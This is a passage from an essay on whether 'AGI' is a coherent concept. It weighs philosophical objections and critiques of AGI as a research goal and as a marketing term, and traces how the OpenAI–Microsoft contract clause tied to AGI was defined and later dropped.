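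A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argues the other side with an example based on Wittgenstein's discussion of the word "game". The commenter imagines aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. Some people say this is a game because the aliens do it for fun, and others say it isn't because it involves no choices. The word worked well until an unfamiliar case appeared, and the commenter thinks the same has happened to "intelligence" with the arrival of AI. This may well be true of present models, and it is a reason to describe them in more detail, but it doesn't show that nothing could be a clear case.

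AGI is harder to recognise than adulthood, because adulthood depends mainly on age, while a machine can improve in some ways and not in others. A machine that gets better at mathematics may be no closer to AGI if it still can't remember what happened the day before. But a machine that earned full marks on all ten abilities, outdid skilled adults at nearly every mental task and did almost all paid work better than people would clearly be AGI, because it would satisfy every definition discussed here. The lack of an agreed threshold therefore doesn't make the concept empty.

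The article on 虎嗅 argues that GPT-6 isn't AGI because people are still debating whether it is, and the debate would stop if a model had really crossed the threshold. This doesn't follow. People who define AGI differently can agree on everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, just as biologists can know all about a virus and still disagree about whether it is alive.

Mueller's point has more force against predictions that everything will change at the moment AGI arrives, because those predictions depend on a fairly narrow boundary. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom 吴 cites, expects AGI to blend smoothly into existing growth, and thinks people may be unable to find the turning point even afterwards. A gradual change can still be enormous, as when a baby grows into an adult who can run a company, even though nobody can name the day that person became able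 to do so.

### AGI as a goal and as a sales pitch

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the more practical objection that a whole field shouldn't be organised around a goal its members understand differently. They don't argue that AGI is impossible, and they don't object to contested concepts as such. Disagreement about what privacy and fairness mean, for example, can be healthy because it lets the concepts adapt as technology and society change.

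They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. In the "illusion of consensus", people fail to notice that they want different things because they use the same term. A laboratory that wants to automate office work and another that wants to understand human thinking may both say they are working on AGI. In "generality debt", researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Vague goals also produce bad science, since nobody can refute the claim that a system is a step towards something undefined.

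Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition for reducing scientific and social questions to economic value. They would probably also object to a definition based on ten abilities and a score, because someone has to decide which abilities matter, and they regard this as partly a political and ethical choice. They recommend setting several specific goals instead of one and including a wider range of people in choosing them.

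This is mostly good advice, and a person can follow it while believing that AGI is coherent and possible. But it doesn't show that a field must do without a vague common aim. Medicine aims at health, which is also contested and value-laden, but its researchers run trials that measure blood pressure or survival. AI research could treat AGI the same way, provided researchers don't mistake progress on one test for progress towards everything the term suggests.

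The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), charge that the term's vagueness serves the people who sell AGI. A company can tell investors that AGI is near without promising anything they could later check, or announce that AGI has arrived whenever it has a new product. The events of September fit this charge rather well, since Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers need and he named no test that could have proved him wrong. 吴 reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said shortly before that AGI was very loosely defined and had come close to calling it an irrelevant marketing term.

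But the charge is about how people use the word, and a seller can mislead buyers with a coherent concept, as fraudsters do when they sell fake gold. Not everyone who defines AGI has something to sell. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry's claims, helped to write the ten-ability definition, under which OpenAI's newest model at the time scored barely more than half marks. The best response to a seller who benefits from vagueness is to ask which definition they mean.

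### A contract that depended on the line

The comparison with "adult" fails when something valuable depends on exactly where the line is. That is why lawmakers set the voting age at a specific birthday rather than at "adulthood". The choice of birthday is somewhat arbitrary, but it works because anyone can check a date of birth and age is an adequate guide to maturity.

OpenAI and Microsoft had no fixed date for AGI's arrival. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces their attempts to set one. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company, so Microsoft's commercial rights would end when AGI arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare that AGI had arrived and Microsoft a reason to deny it. The only public definition was in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as systems that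 outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

According to documents reported in 2024, the companies agreed in 2023 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This definition was more precise, but it measured profit rather than intelligence. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A highly intelligent machine, meanwhile, might earn little if rivals sold equally good ones cheaply. The definition also left room for dispute, because someone had to judge whether a system was able to make such profits before it had made them.

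In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A procedure like this can make a vague standard workable, much as juries decide whether a driver took reasonable care. But juries can draw on many earlier cases and a shared sense of how people drive, while the panel would have had no earlier AGI to compare with. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, so they would expire even if the panel never verified AGI.

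On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI threshold from their agreement. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a cap. Willison took this to mean the AGI clause was dead. When a reporter asked Brockman in September whether he was officially announcing AGI, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of an idea about OpenAI's mission.
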